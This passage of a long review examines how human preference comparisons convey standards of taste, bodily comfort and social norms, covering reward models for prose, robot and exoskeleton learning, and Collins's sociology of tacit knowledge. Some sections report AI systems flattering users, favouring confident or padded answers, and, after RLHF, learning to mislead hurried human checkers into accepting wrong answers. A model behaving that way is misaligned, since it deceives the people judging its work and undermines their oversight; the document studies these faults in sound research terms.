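Recognising AI text is enough to get the first score, and a commercial AI detector scored 100% on the same collection. That ability is less useful for comparing two human writers, and there the training seems to have conveyed something about good prose. The training didn't help predict the general public's votes, perhaps because the public has a different standard from professional writers.

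Nine professional writers then ranked new texts. They agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than one point. When the reward model chose the best of 20 AI revisions, the writers ranked its choice above both a randomly chosen revision and the first draft. The reward model could therefore select better work, although the researchers say the results were still nowhere near expert writing.

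### What an author's books conveyed

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI writing with passages by graduates of leading American creative writing programmes. The AI and the graduates imitated well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. The judges were 28 readers with the same kind of training as the graduates and 516 other college-educated readers.

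At first, the AI models got only instructions and a few examples. The study's odds ratios imply that expert readers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, while other readers did so about 57% of the time. The researchers then trained a version of ChatGPT on each of 30 authors' complete works. After this training, expert readers chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for similarity to the author's style. Other readers chose it 70% of the time for quality.

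The original models had already been through preference training, and their prose suited the general readers. The comparisons used in that training may therefore have conveyed a broad public's standard well. Extra training on books conveyed qualities that the expert readers had found lacking, such as an individual voice and freedom from stock phrases. Before the extra training, clichés explained about 16% of the link between how easily a passage could be detected as AI writing and how much experts disliked it, and afterwards they explained almost none. An AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier passages and 3% of the later ones.

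A learner can see thousands of an author's choices of word and rhythm in a novel, but can learn from a the verdict only which passage a reader thought was better. However, the model's imitations were no better for authors with more text, which suggests that it needed only enough of an author's writing to find a voice it could already approximate. The study also doesn't compare the two methods on equal terms, since nobody trained a model on the expert readers' choices.

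### Length, confidence and flattery

A reward model that hasn't learned quality may have learned features that often accompany it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this in "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" (2025) by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Preference models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices conflicted with people's in about 40% of cases. On average, the five features correlated positively with a strong reward model's choices (0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12), so the models' bias toward these features did not simply reflect what people like.

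Other faults come from the judges. "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a persuasive, flattering answer over a correct one. "Taming Overconfidence in LLMs" (Leng et al., 2024) reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality.

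Training a model to raise such scores can make its answers harder to judge. In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check answers to difficult questions. After preference training, the model was no better at the tasks, but it had learned from the comparisons what convinces a hurried person. The rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming problems.

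Researchers can correct a known fault by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version is rejected. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the models' excess preference for these features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. As with handwriting in school essays, somebody first had to suspect each feature. Researchers also have to name the fault before they can construct such pairs, so they put part of the standard into words.

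### Putting learned preferences into words

"Inverse Constitutional AI" (Findeis and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to turn recorded choices into written principles. A language model suggests principles, such as a preference for concise answers, that could explain individual choices. The method groups similar principles, tests each against the data, and keeps a short list that lets another language model reproduce many of the original choices.

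Movva and colleagues began "What's In My Human Feedback?" (2025) by looking for statistical patterns in preference data. They trained a network to break the differences between paired answers into a small set of features, used a language model to describe each feature in words, and measured how well the features predicted people's choices. Across seven datasets, a few describable features accounted for most of what an ordinary black-box reward model could predict.

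Different groups of judges preferred different features. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while paid judges in two other datasets disliked them. Users of a popular website for comparing chatbots tended to vote against answers that refused a request, even when the alternative was toxic. Reversing those votes in the training data made the resulting model much safer without reducing its general performance.

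Most of this signal looks relational in Collins's terms, because the judges could probably have said that they liked jokes if asked. But these datasets mostly contain everyday requests, and paid judges often work from written instructions, so the result may not apply to a connoisseur's finer distinctions. The part of the signal without a readable description could contain tacit knowledge, but it could also be a mixture of minor features.

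A description that predicts a judge's choices may still explain them wrongly, because several standards can fit the same choices, as they did for the tailor's apprentice. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that finding out which rule produces a network's answers requires examining its internal structure. Doing the same for a human judge is much harder.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared rules extracted from experts' work with what experts say about that work. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors and summarised their response to a child's mistake as three steps. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to describe how the experts think. These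 pairs are much like preference data in which the expert's reply is the preferred one.

People who had never tutored mathematics then each studied one set of steps and wrote their own replies. On a ten-point scale, those who studied the steps extracted from conversations came about half a point closer to the experts' scores than those who studied the interview-based steps. Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations worked no better than the interview-based ones, so the conversations contributed to the improvement.

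About four-fifths of the advantage was in how caring the replies sounded. The extracted steps told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and finish with encouragement, while the interview-based steps listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. The two groups' replies did not differ significantly in usefulness. GPT-4o also gave the scores, and in a related test it rated its own replies, written with the extracted steps, above the experts' replies. Experienced tutors rated a sample to check the criteria, but GPT-4o may still value praise more than the experts do. The result is good evidence that interviews can miss a simple habit, but weaker evidence that the model found deep tacit knowledge.

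### Reasons and bare cases

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used their edited paragraphs to test whether explanations help a model learn which writing is better. They had another language model, guided by five examples from professional writers, explain why each edited version was better than the original. Then they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with and without these explanations.

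Training with explanations raised the model's average accuracy from 57.6% to 70.2%, even though it had no explanations during the test. On new pairs of drafts and edits, the kind it had trained on, accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.9%. On longer stories, it rose from 45.1% to 80.5%. The model had learned to handle familiar kinds of pairs from choices alone, and the explanations mostly helped when the material changed. A much smaller model of another type reached 67.7% without explanations, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

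"Teaching Claude Why" (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports a similar pattern for ethical behaviour. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model on a different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. The study did not test pairwise feedback, and the advice differed from the bare cases in more ways than including reasons. Still, the results support the prediction that a learner without reasons will do worst on the extend test.

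Studies conflict on whether a model judges quality better when it writes out its own reasoning first. Tong and colleagues' judge model reasoned before each choice and did well. In Gong and colleagues' study, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about a pitch scored 40.3%, well below the models that had learned directly from tier labels. Ying and colleagues credit explicit reasoning for an accuracy of 81.8% on English writing, but only one of the three reward models that reasoned before scoring achieved it. The other two got between 50% and 63%. A model's own reasoning contains no new information about what the human judge had in mind, so there is no strong reason to expect it to have the same effect as a judge's explanation.

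### Teaching a standard or selecting one

In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers, without any preference feedback. People rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with users. If so, feedback on taste would select a standard the model already has.

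Later work made this look too simple, because improving an ability seems to take more data than selecting a style. "Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) varied the number of training examples and tested models on tasks with checkable answers. A few examples were enough to change a model's style, but its performance on mathematics and complex questions kept improving with more examples.

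The experiments on taste contain both patterns. Three results suggest selection, in which feedback brings out knowledge the model already has. GPT-4.1 could rank most management pitches before it saw any journal decisions, and a judge without citation training produced most of the improvement in proposed research ideas. Only a thousand edited paragraphs taught a reward model to recognise AI prose almost perfectly, which would be surprising if it had to learn the difference from nothing.

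Training a model to predict citations looks more like teaching it a standard than selecting one it already had. Accuracy kept rising as Tong and colleagues added data, by a similar amount each time the quantity grew by the same factor, and training on physics papers helped with physics much more than training on computer science papers did. If the model only had to select a standard, it should have stopped improving sooner. But many of the pairs may have taught it facts about each field that researchers could have stated, such as which problems were attracting work.

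## Experiments on physical skill and bodily comfort

A video of a robot picking up a glass shows a judge where the fingers went but not how hard they squeezed, whereas a judge comparing two paragraphs can read everything the model wrote. People's knowledge of physical work is largely somatic, meaning it is tacit because of how bodies and brains work. Somatic knowledge includes three things, which comparisons convey to different extents.

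| What a person knows | Example | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| How a movement should look | A somersault goes all the way round and ends upright | Anyone who can see it |
| How it should feel | A leg brace pulls at the right point in the stride | The person wearing the brace |
| How to perform it | How hard to push off and when to tuck | Nobody directly, because judges see or feel only the result |

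### The simulated backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known success in teaching how a movement should look. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from a person's choices between pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the person chose the one that came closer to a backflip. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which guided the robot's practice, and the person then compared clips of the new movements. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another. Nobody wrote a formula for a good backflip, and demonstrating one would have been difficult because people don't have a body like Hopper's.

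The judges knew what a backflip looks like but not what forces Hopper's joints needed at each moment, so their choices could not convey those forces. The robot found them by trial and error in simulation, where it could fall any number of times without breaking. This practice was mostly unsupervised, since people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learners' experience in these experiments.

The judges were the researchers, who understood how the system learned, so other people might have needed more comparisons. But Christiano and colleagues also hired contractors to make comparisons for standard simulated tasks and gave them only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors' choices usually ranged from half as useful to just as useful as error-free choices generated from the task's true score.

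The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In some tests with computer-generated choices, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which made the rallies very long.

Later researchers have taught harder movements in similar amounts of time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a double backflip after 34 minutes and 1,032 preferences, and a two-legged figure doing the splits after 40 minutes and 616 preferences. The judges compared groups of movements, and each comparison produced several preferences, so they made far fewer separate decisions than there were preferences.

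Comparisons by observers have also worked on a physical robot. Engineers normally tune a two-legged robot's walk by hand, which is slow because they have to guess how each setting will affect the result. In *POLAR* (2022), people watched pairs of walks and picked the better one, which led to stable, efficient and natural walking. Their choices selected settings for software that could already generate walks, so the robot didn't have to learn to walk from scratch.

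### Forces that leave no visible trace

The original scoring rules for the simulated robots subtracted points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching the robot can't see torque. Without it, the robots could use more force than a movement needed, which is harmless in a simulation but might overheat a real motor.

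Grip force is a similar problem. Suppose a robot holds a glass of weight W between two fingers, and each finger presses on it with force N. If μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass, the glass stays up as long as

N ≥ W / (2μ)

A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If it is held between two fingers and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass cracks at 40 newtons, grips of 4 and 35 newtons look identical on video, and the judge can choose between them only at random or because of something else in the clips. More comparisons don't help, because they can convey that a held glass is better than a dropped one and an intact glass better than a broken one, but not that the 35-newton grip came close to breaking the glass.

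A judge can assess other forces from the results they leave. A robot that presses too hard with a peeler, for example, removes flesh along with the skin. *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) describes a robot that first learned to peel real produce and then refined its technique using human preferences about the thickness, length and continuity of the peel. Pressure is harder to judge in a task like wiping a table, where light and firm strokes may leave it equally clean. *TacStyle* (2026) uses wiping pressure as an example of a preference that people find hard to specify.

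*Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020) measured how much experts miss when they judge a prosthetic foot by watching someone walk on it. Seven people with below-knee amputations walked on a prosthetic foot whose stiffness changed between walks, while several prosthetists, who fit such feet for a living, watched from the side. After each walk, the wearer and the prosthetists separately recorded whether they would make the foot stiffer or softer. Each wearer did 39 walks, covering 13 levels of stiffness.

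The wearers' answers were much more consistent, varying around their preferred stiffness with a standard deviation of 5.6%, compared with 23% for the prosthetists. These figures imply that if the foot were 10% stiffer than a person preferred, a typical wearer would ask for a softer one about 96% of the time, and a typical prosthetist about 67% of the time. *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion* reports a separate experiment in which wearers could identify a stiffness change of just 7.7% with 75% accuracy. When Shepherd and Rouse later let wearers and prosthetists choose a stiffness together, one prosthetist largely left the decision to the wearer because the changes were too small to see.

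On average, the prosthetists also preferred a foot 26% stiffer than the wearers did. Wearers can feel when their muscles are tired or when they don't trust their balance, which an observer may not notice. But the prosthetists had seen many patients, and one wearer accepted a much stiffer foot because the prosthetist might know what was best in the long term. The wearers' consistency shows that their standard was more precise, but not that it was better for their health.

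### Comparisons by the person wearing the device

A wearer's judgments can convey what observers miss. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* with Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that helps people with impaired legs to walk. Three people without impairments walked in it while software chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each walk, they said whether they liked it more or less than the one before. They compared only consecutive walks because people had trouble remembering more than two walks.

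After 20 walks, each person tried, in random order, three step lengths that the software had rated high, average and low, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them as the software had predicted. The chance of this happening with random rankings was 1 in 216.

The wearers could also ask for longer or shorter steps, which is a correction rather than a comparison. In the researchers' simulations, such requests always improved learning, so the experiment doesn't show what comparisons can do alone. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) used only comparisons in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*. Eight people walked with a hip exoskeleton, tried two patterns of assistance for 20 seconds each, and picked one. After 12 choices, the software selected a favourite for each person from 40 patterns. The wearers consistently preferred these favourites to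 altered versions.

Twelve choices can be enough because picking one pattern out of 40 takes about 5.3 bits of information. The final check was not very demanding, since the altered versions changed the peak torque by 2 newton-metres out of a total range of 3. The software also scored each pattern with a weighted sum of its six features, which can represent a preference for earlier or later assistance but not for a time in the middle.

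Wearers can be even quicker when they control the settings themselves. University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) describes an experiment in which people wearing ankle exoskeletons touched points on a blank grid. Each point changed the strength and timing of the assistance, but the wearers didn't know what they were adjusting and chose only by feel. First-time users found the setting they liked in an average of one minute and 45 seconds. Height and weight, which experts often use to tune such devices, had no effect on the settings people preferred.

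The preferred settings changed as people got used to the device. First-time users came to want more assistance during the experiment, and experienced users wanted much more than first-time users did. A learning algorithm that stopped collecting feedback after the first session would therefore soon rely on outdated preferences, even though the wearer's body had hardly changed.

Comfort also seems to involve more than saving effort. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 people adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton by remote control. They took 10.9 minutes on average, and the settings they chose cut the energy cost of walking by 16.6% compared with wearing the device switched off. But moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy cost, so saving energy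 can't easily explain their exact choices. In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) wrote that researchers did not yet understand which physiological factors drive prosthesis wearers' preferences.

These experiments count against the simple claim that comparisons can't convey bodily knowledge. A wearer's choices can convey a standard of comfort that neither the wearer nor a physiologist can put into words. The learner needs a record of whatever causes the feeling, but it doesn't have to feel anything itself. For an exoskeleton, that record is its own settings.

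The same method could work wherever a machine touches a person. *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a robot arm that uses a person's feedback to learn how much force they will accept. Its method needed less feedback than the alternatives and exceeded people's limits less often.

But the wearers chose among movements that the exoskeletons could already perform, rather than teaching the machines how to walk. Engineers had computed a stable gait in advance for each of Atalante's step lengths, and Ramella and colleagues limited the torque to a range they expected to be comfortable.

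### What demonstrations add and what they get wrong

People don't always want a machine to move as they do, so demonstrating a movement doesn't always convey how they want the machine to perform it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator. On a later day, the students rode as passengers in simulated self-driving cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and, without their knowledge, their own. They rated each style instead of choosing between pairs.

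Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one part of the route, and on average the students preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own. On each part, at least 80% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but about half of them misidentified that style. A car that imitated the students would have learned habits they disliked as passengers, while their ratings conveyed how they wanted it to drive. However, the simulator did not move, so the students rated the styles without feeling any hard braking. Their preferences also varied with the traffic situation, so preferences learned on the motorway might not apply to city streets.

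Demonstrations are much more valuable when a learner is unlikely to discover a good performance by itself. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested demonstrations and pairwise comparisons on nine video games. With comparisons alone, the learner made no progress in two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach the first key. A beginner pressing buttons at random almost never reaches it, so the judge has no clip of that success to prefer.

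An expert's recording shows the learner where to go. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and a single recorded game often made a significant difference. But demonstrations worsened the results in Enduro, a racing game that the expert played poorly. Comparisons also helped, since learners that received both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in most of the games. In most of these tests, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons, so careless judges did not cause the failures in the two difficult games.

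### Teaching robots to use touch

A demonstration recorded only by a camera can also leave out contact force, which is difficult to infer from motion alone (*ReDex*, 2026). Several robotics groups have therefore built equipment that records what a demonstrator's hand does or lets the demonstrator feel what the robot touches.

In *ManipForce* (2025), people performed tasks with a handheld device that recorded both forces and images. Robots trained on both averaged about 83% success across six tasks, far higher than robots trained on images alone. In *ACE-F* (2025), people controlled a simulated robot remotely, with or without feeling the resistance it met. Feeling the resistance improved their demonstrations most at wiping a table, because they could control how hard they pressed. Robots trained on those demonstrations also wiped better, but by a smaller margin.

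Corrections can convey force too. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) let a person gently adjust a robot's movement while it worked, then trained the robot on those adjustments and on the contact forces. This improved its success rate by over 50% on two difficult tasks, flipping a book and assembling a belt. *FAWAM* (2026) lets an operator feel the contact through a second robot arm and take over when something goes wrong. The robot then learns from the difference between the operator's command and its own. Each correction has a direction and an amount, like the measured errors in the line-drawing experiments, whereas a comparison only identifies the better of two attempts.

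Pairwise preferences have also improved real robots, mostly on qualities that a judge can see. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks such as folding shorts, putting toast on a plate and setting a table. If one attempt is faster and another is safer, it is unclear which a judge should prefer overall, so judges named the qualities that mattered, such as speed or carefulness, and chose a winner for each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used a single overall preference or a simple record of success and failure.

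Separate choices also let the robot combine qualities that no single example had together. In one simulated task, the starting data showed the robot moving quickly to the left peg and slowly to the right peg, and the researchers wanted it to move quickly to the right peg. A single overall preference would have mixed up speed and direction. But judges who name qualities are putting part of their standard into words, so these gains don't show what unexplained choices can achieve.

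The success rates come from different robots and tasks, so they can't show which kind of feedback is best. The kinds of feedback also overlap. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's decision to take over from a robot as a preference for the person's action over the robot's. This produces something like pairwise data, but one of the two actions is a demonstration by someone who can do the task.

### Finding its own way

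A robot might not need human bodily knowledge if people can convey what good work is, because it could then find its own way of doing the work. This argument is convincing for Hopper, since a gymnast's sense of when to tuck would be of little use to a robot with one leg and no arms. Robots can also measure some things that people have to feel. For example, an engineer can limit a motor's torque with a sensor and a rule, without conveying anyone's sense of effort.

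This works only if the result shows everything that matters. A robot that has learned to grip a glass with 35 newtons of force has met the judge's standard, but it may break a slightly thinner glass.

The robot must also be able to fail many times. Ibarz and colleagues trained their learners for 50 million steps per game, which is about 940 hours of play at normal speed. Computers can run games much faster, but a physical robot would have to move continuously for 39 days to get as much practice. Torne and colleagues consider a standard trial-and-error algorithm too inefficient for real robots, so they trained theirs on recorded attempts instead.

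Learning by trial and error is also dangerous for some skills. A robot can safely learn to fold shorts this way, but its mistakes could injure someone if it were learning to shave a face or lift a patient. An exoskeleton that tried random gaits could make its wearer fall, so it is safer to compute stable gaits first.

Practising in simulation avoids these dangers, but simulators still have trouble reproducing contact accurately. *ReDex* therefore first uses simulation to teach a robot hand the basic movement, without a sense of touch. A person then physically corrects individual fingers of the real hand while the robot controls the others, and the robot learns how hard to press from these corrections and the measured forces.

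## Evidence from communities and deployed AI on shared norms

No instrument can measure whether a joke is out of place at a funeral the way a sensor can measure how hard a robot presses. People judge such things by norms they share with a community. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge and thinks people acquire it only by taking part in the community. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of what communities write and then adjust them using human feedback, but the models don't belong to any of these communities. How well they handle shared norms is therefore evidence of how much a learner can pick up without membership.

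### Feedback as a late upbringing

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes human feedback as "retrospective socialisation". Children learn to speak and acquire basic moral ideas in their families, learn to write at school, and later join specialist groups through work or higher education. A language model starts partway through the school stage, with text from the internet, so it misses the years when a few trusted people call the same things by the same names every day. Collins speculates that this consistency gives children their first idea of truth. Internet text presents every opinion at once, including those of small groups that post a lot.

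Collins imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and has the whole internet but no family. The baby would be conscious, but he thinks it would form no stable picture of the world. His objection to language models is therefore about their upbringing and doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

On this view, developers act as substitute parents who arrive late. When asked how to make a bomb, an early version of GPT-4 gave a general overview, and a later version refused. Collins also cites a report that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to workers in Kenya, who labelled the toxic ones. He remarks that many societies seem to share basic moral categories. If so, feedback can convey the most widely shared norms even when the judges live far from the users.

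Collins calls these interventions "the return of GOFAI", short for good old-fashioned AI. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed experts and wrote their knowledge into software as rules. Some modern controls resemble this. A filter that blocks a list of phrases is a hand-written rule, and a rubric or a written constitution comes close to one. But the label is wrong for the part of feedback that relies on comparisons, because a reward model learns from judges' rankings rather than from hand-written rules. Collins himself quotes a description of this procedure.

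Two of Collins's complaints about the old programs do apply to comparisons, however. Stored choices stay the same when society changes, just as the rules in those programs did. Somebody also has to decide whose judgement to include, and Collins worries that the wealthy founders of AI companies will make that decision.

He does not test whether it matters that the socialisation comes late. If pretraining has already taught a model to tell a cruel remark from a kind one, late feedback may be enough to make it choose the kind one. Late feedback is less likely to be enough for norms that a community rarely writes down.

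### The physicists and the fringe paper

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes such a case from Collins's long fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists. Collins sent a small group of them a paper arguing that detectors like theirs could not do what the physicists believed. Its author was a university physics professor, and one respondent called the paper "professionally done", with clear figures and well-explained equations. The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further.

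Collins listed eight grounds for ignoring the paper, the first from his own knowledge of the field and the other seven from the physicists' explanations. The right-hand column is an assessment of whether an outsider could apply each ground using written records.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | Could an outsider apply it? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed their attention elsewhere | No |
| Tacit aspects of its style | Doubtful |
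| They had never heard of the journal | Partly, from how often the field cites it |
| They had never heard of the author | Partly, from the same records |
| They had never come across this article or similar ones by the author | Partly |
| The author had achieved little in science | Mostly |
| The journal and paper relied on a small circle of authors who cited each other | Yes, given a cut-off |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, and the field had moved on | Mostly |

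Collins and Thorne call nearly all of these judgements tacit. They accept that someone could build an index of self-citation but say it would be hard to know where to set the limit. They joke that their own paper, which cites Collins many times, might exceed it.

The physicists stated most of their grounds for judging papers when Collins asked, so these grounds are not tacit in the usual sense. Collins and Thorne argue that people learn to make these judgements by talking to other experts for years. "I've never heard of the journal" is evidence against a paper only when the speaker knows the journals that matter, and a stranger to physics has never heard of any of them. A physicist can therefore tell someone this reason without passing on the knowledge of journals that makes it informative.

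The study observed only the physicists, and Collins and Thorne did not report showing the paper to a language model. They infer that models would lack the physicists' judgement because models learn from writing, while experts form that judgement largely by talking within closed groups. They concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria, since the written record contains little that supports fringe claims. But they argue that physicists would not trust a statistical measure of relevance, because it would exclude every radical new idea.

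The physicists' own grounds carry some of the same risk. An unknown author in an unknown journal could be a newcomer with a brilliant idea, and one respondent mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein". But the community handles some exceptions well. When Joseph Weber, a respected pioneer of the field, made an extraordinary claim about his detectors, his colleagues considered it.

Pairwise choices could probably convey the routine part of this judgement. If physicists picked which of two papers they would rather read, a model given each paper's authors, journal and citations might soon predict most of their picks, much as another model learned to predict citations from pairs of abstracts. It would have more trouble with a case like Weber's, because few pairs would include a wild claim from a respected physicist.

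### What models know about the field

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on models in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They asked a panel of models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detector, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses orbiting each other. Only one or two models flagged that the neutron star was too heavy, as the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None flagged that LIGO could not have detected the pair because the frequency of its signal would be too low. The request to write a paper may have discouraged objections, but a physicist in the field would surely have raised them.

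The standard ChatGPT 5.1 did much better on more familiar questions. Two physicists marked its answers to five questions about the fine-structure constant, a number important in atomic physics. Their marks ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10 and averaged 7.8. These results fit Collins's view that text conveys settled science better than it conveys what experts know about their own instruments.

Collins's own career is hard to reconcile with a stronger version of that view. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and his later work treat language as a large part of what a community shares. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) traces the idea of "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about a field like an expert without being able to practise it, to his years among the gravitational-wave physicists. Collins is not a physicist, but he has twice passed a test in which he answered questions as if he were one.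 If he learned that much from conversation, other learners may also be able to do so without building detectors.

Collins replies that he heard conversations that models cannot hear. Developers might remove this limit on access by recording meetings. Collins and Thorne accept that a model placed in such a group could pick up some understanding. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, though they say Collins lacks one too.

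### Whether models improve because people write more

Collins and Thorne also argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because the human writing available to them changes. Their main example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed the puzzle online by then, or that developers had inserted the answer.

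In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried a new version in which survivors play the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching to win the car. Collins and Thorne also got 14 replies from people. They set aside four, mostly for lacking an explanation or disputing the original puzzle. The people who wrote the other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would catch up within a year or two, once people had written about the new puzzle.

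The models clearly missed something that people noticed. But the prediction can't show why models improve, because better reasoning would also eventually lead them to mention the goat. Another of Collins's tests counts against his explanation. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats leave droppings on their way in, and ChatGPT answered perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

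A much larger difficulty arose in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). Mathematicians had sought a proof since 1859 and nobody had written one, so Claude cannot have absorbed it from human writing. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

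Collins and Thorne write that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that people have not written about. This no longer holds as a general claim. They accept that changes to a model's design and training can improve it, and they allow an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress means solving set puzzles. But if that exception covers the Riemann hypothesis, it covers a great deal of difficult and original work.

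The proof is less relevant to shared norms. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can be trained in mathematics on whether its attempts succeed. For questions such as whether a paper is worth a physicist's time, a model still depends on what people write, say or choose, because no program can check the answer.

### Predicting everyday norms

People's writing seems to contain a lot of information about everyday norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to predict the average rating of every scenario.

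| Model | Average error, in points | Share of people who were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favoured the models, because they predicted the average rating while people gave their own. Suppose three people rate chewing gum in class 4, 6 and 8, and all three know that the average is 6. Two of them are still off by 2 points, so a model that answers 6 scores better than they do despite having no more information. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are mostly estimates of a shared standard, not personal tastes. That is plausible for belching in church but less so for kissing at the cinema. Asking people to predict the average as well would settle this.

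Even so, an average error of less than a point on a ten-point scale is impressive for mostly unwritten norms. It is evidence against the idea that only people who live in a society can know what its members find acceptable.

GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but people gave it 6.4 on average, probably because they were thinking of prayer books and hymns. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because "mumbling" usually sounds like a fault, although it is more considerate there than talking aloud. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging their predictions would leave some of the error in place.

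Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' success to "statistical learning over linguistic data alone". But developers had adjusted all four models after pretraining, so we can't tell from the experiment what the models learned from text and what they learned from feedback. Giving the same scenarios to a model before and after its training on human feedback would test this directly.

Pretraining is the more likely source of models' knowledge of norms. Few judges compare answers about belching in a lift, while novels, advice columns and complaints often describe people behaving badly in public. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) offers indirect evidence from exams, on which GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards. Feedback therefore added almost no knowledge of those subjects. It may similarly have trained models to apply norms they had already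 learned in pretraining.

The predictions nearly pass the recognise test, but they don't show that a model would pass the extend test. The Americans gave their ratings in January 2023, and the models had presumably read plenty of text from the same society at around that time. People who live through a change in norms can learn about it from others' reactions, such as a frown on the bus, before anyone writes about it. To test models properly, researchers would have to wait until a norm had shifted, collect new ratings, and check whether a model that had read nothing about the shift could infer it from the new circumstances.

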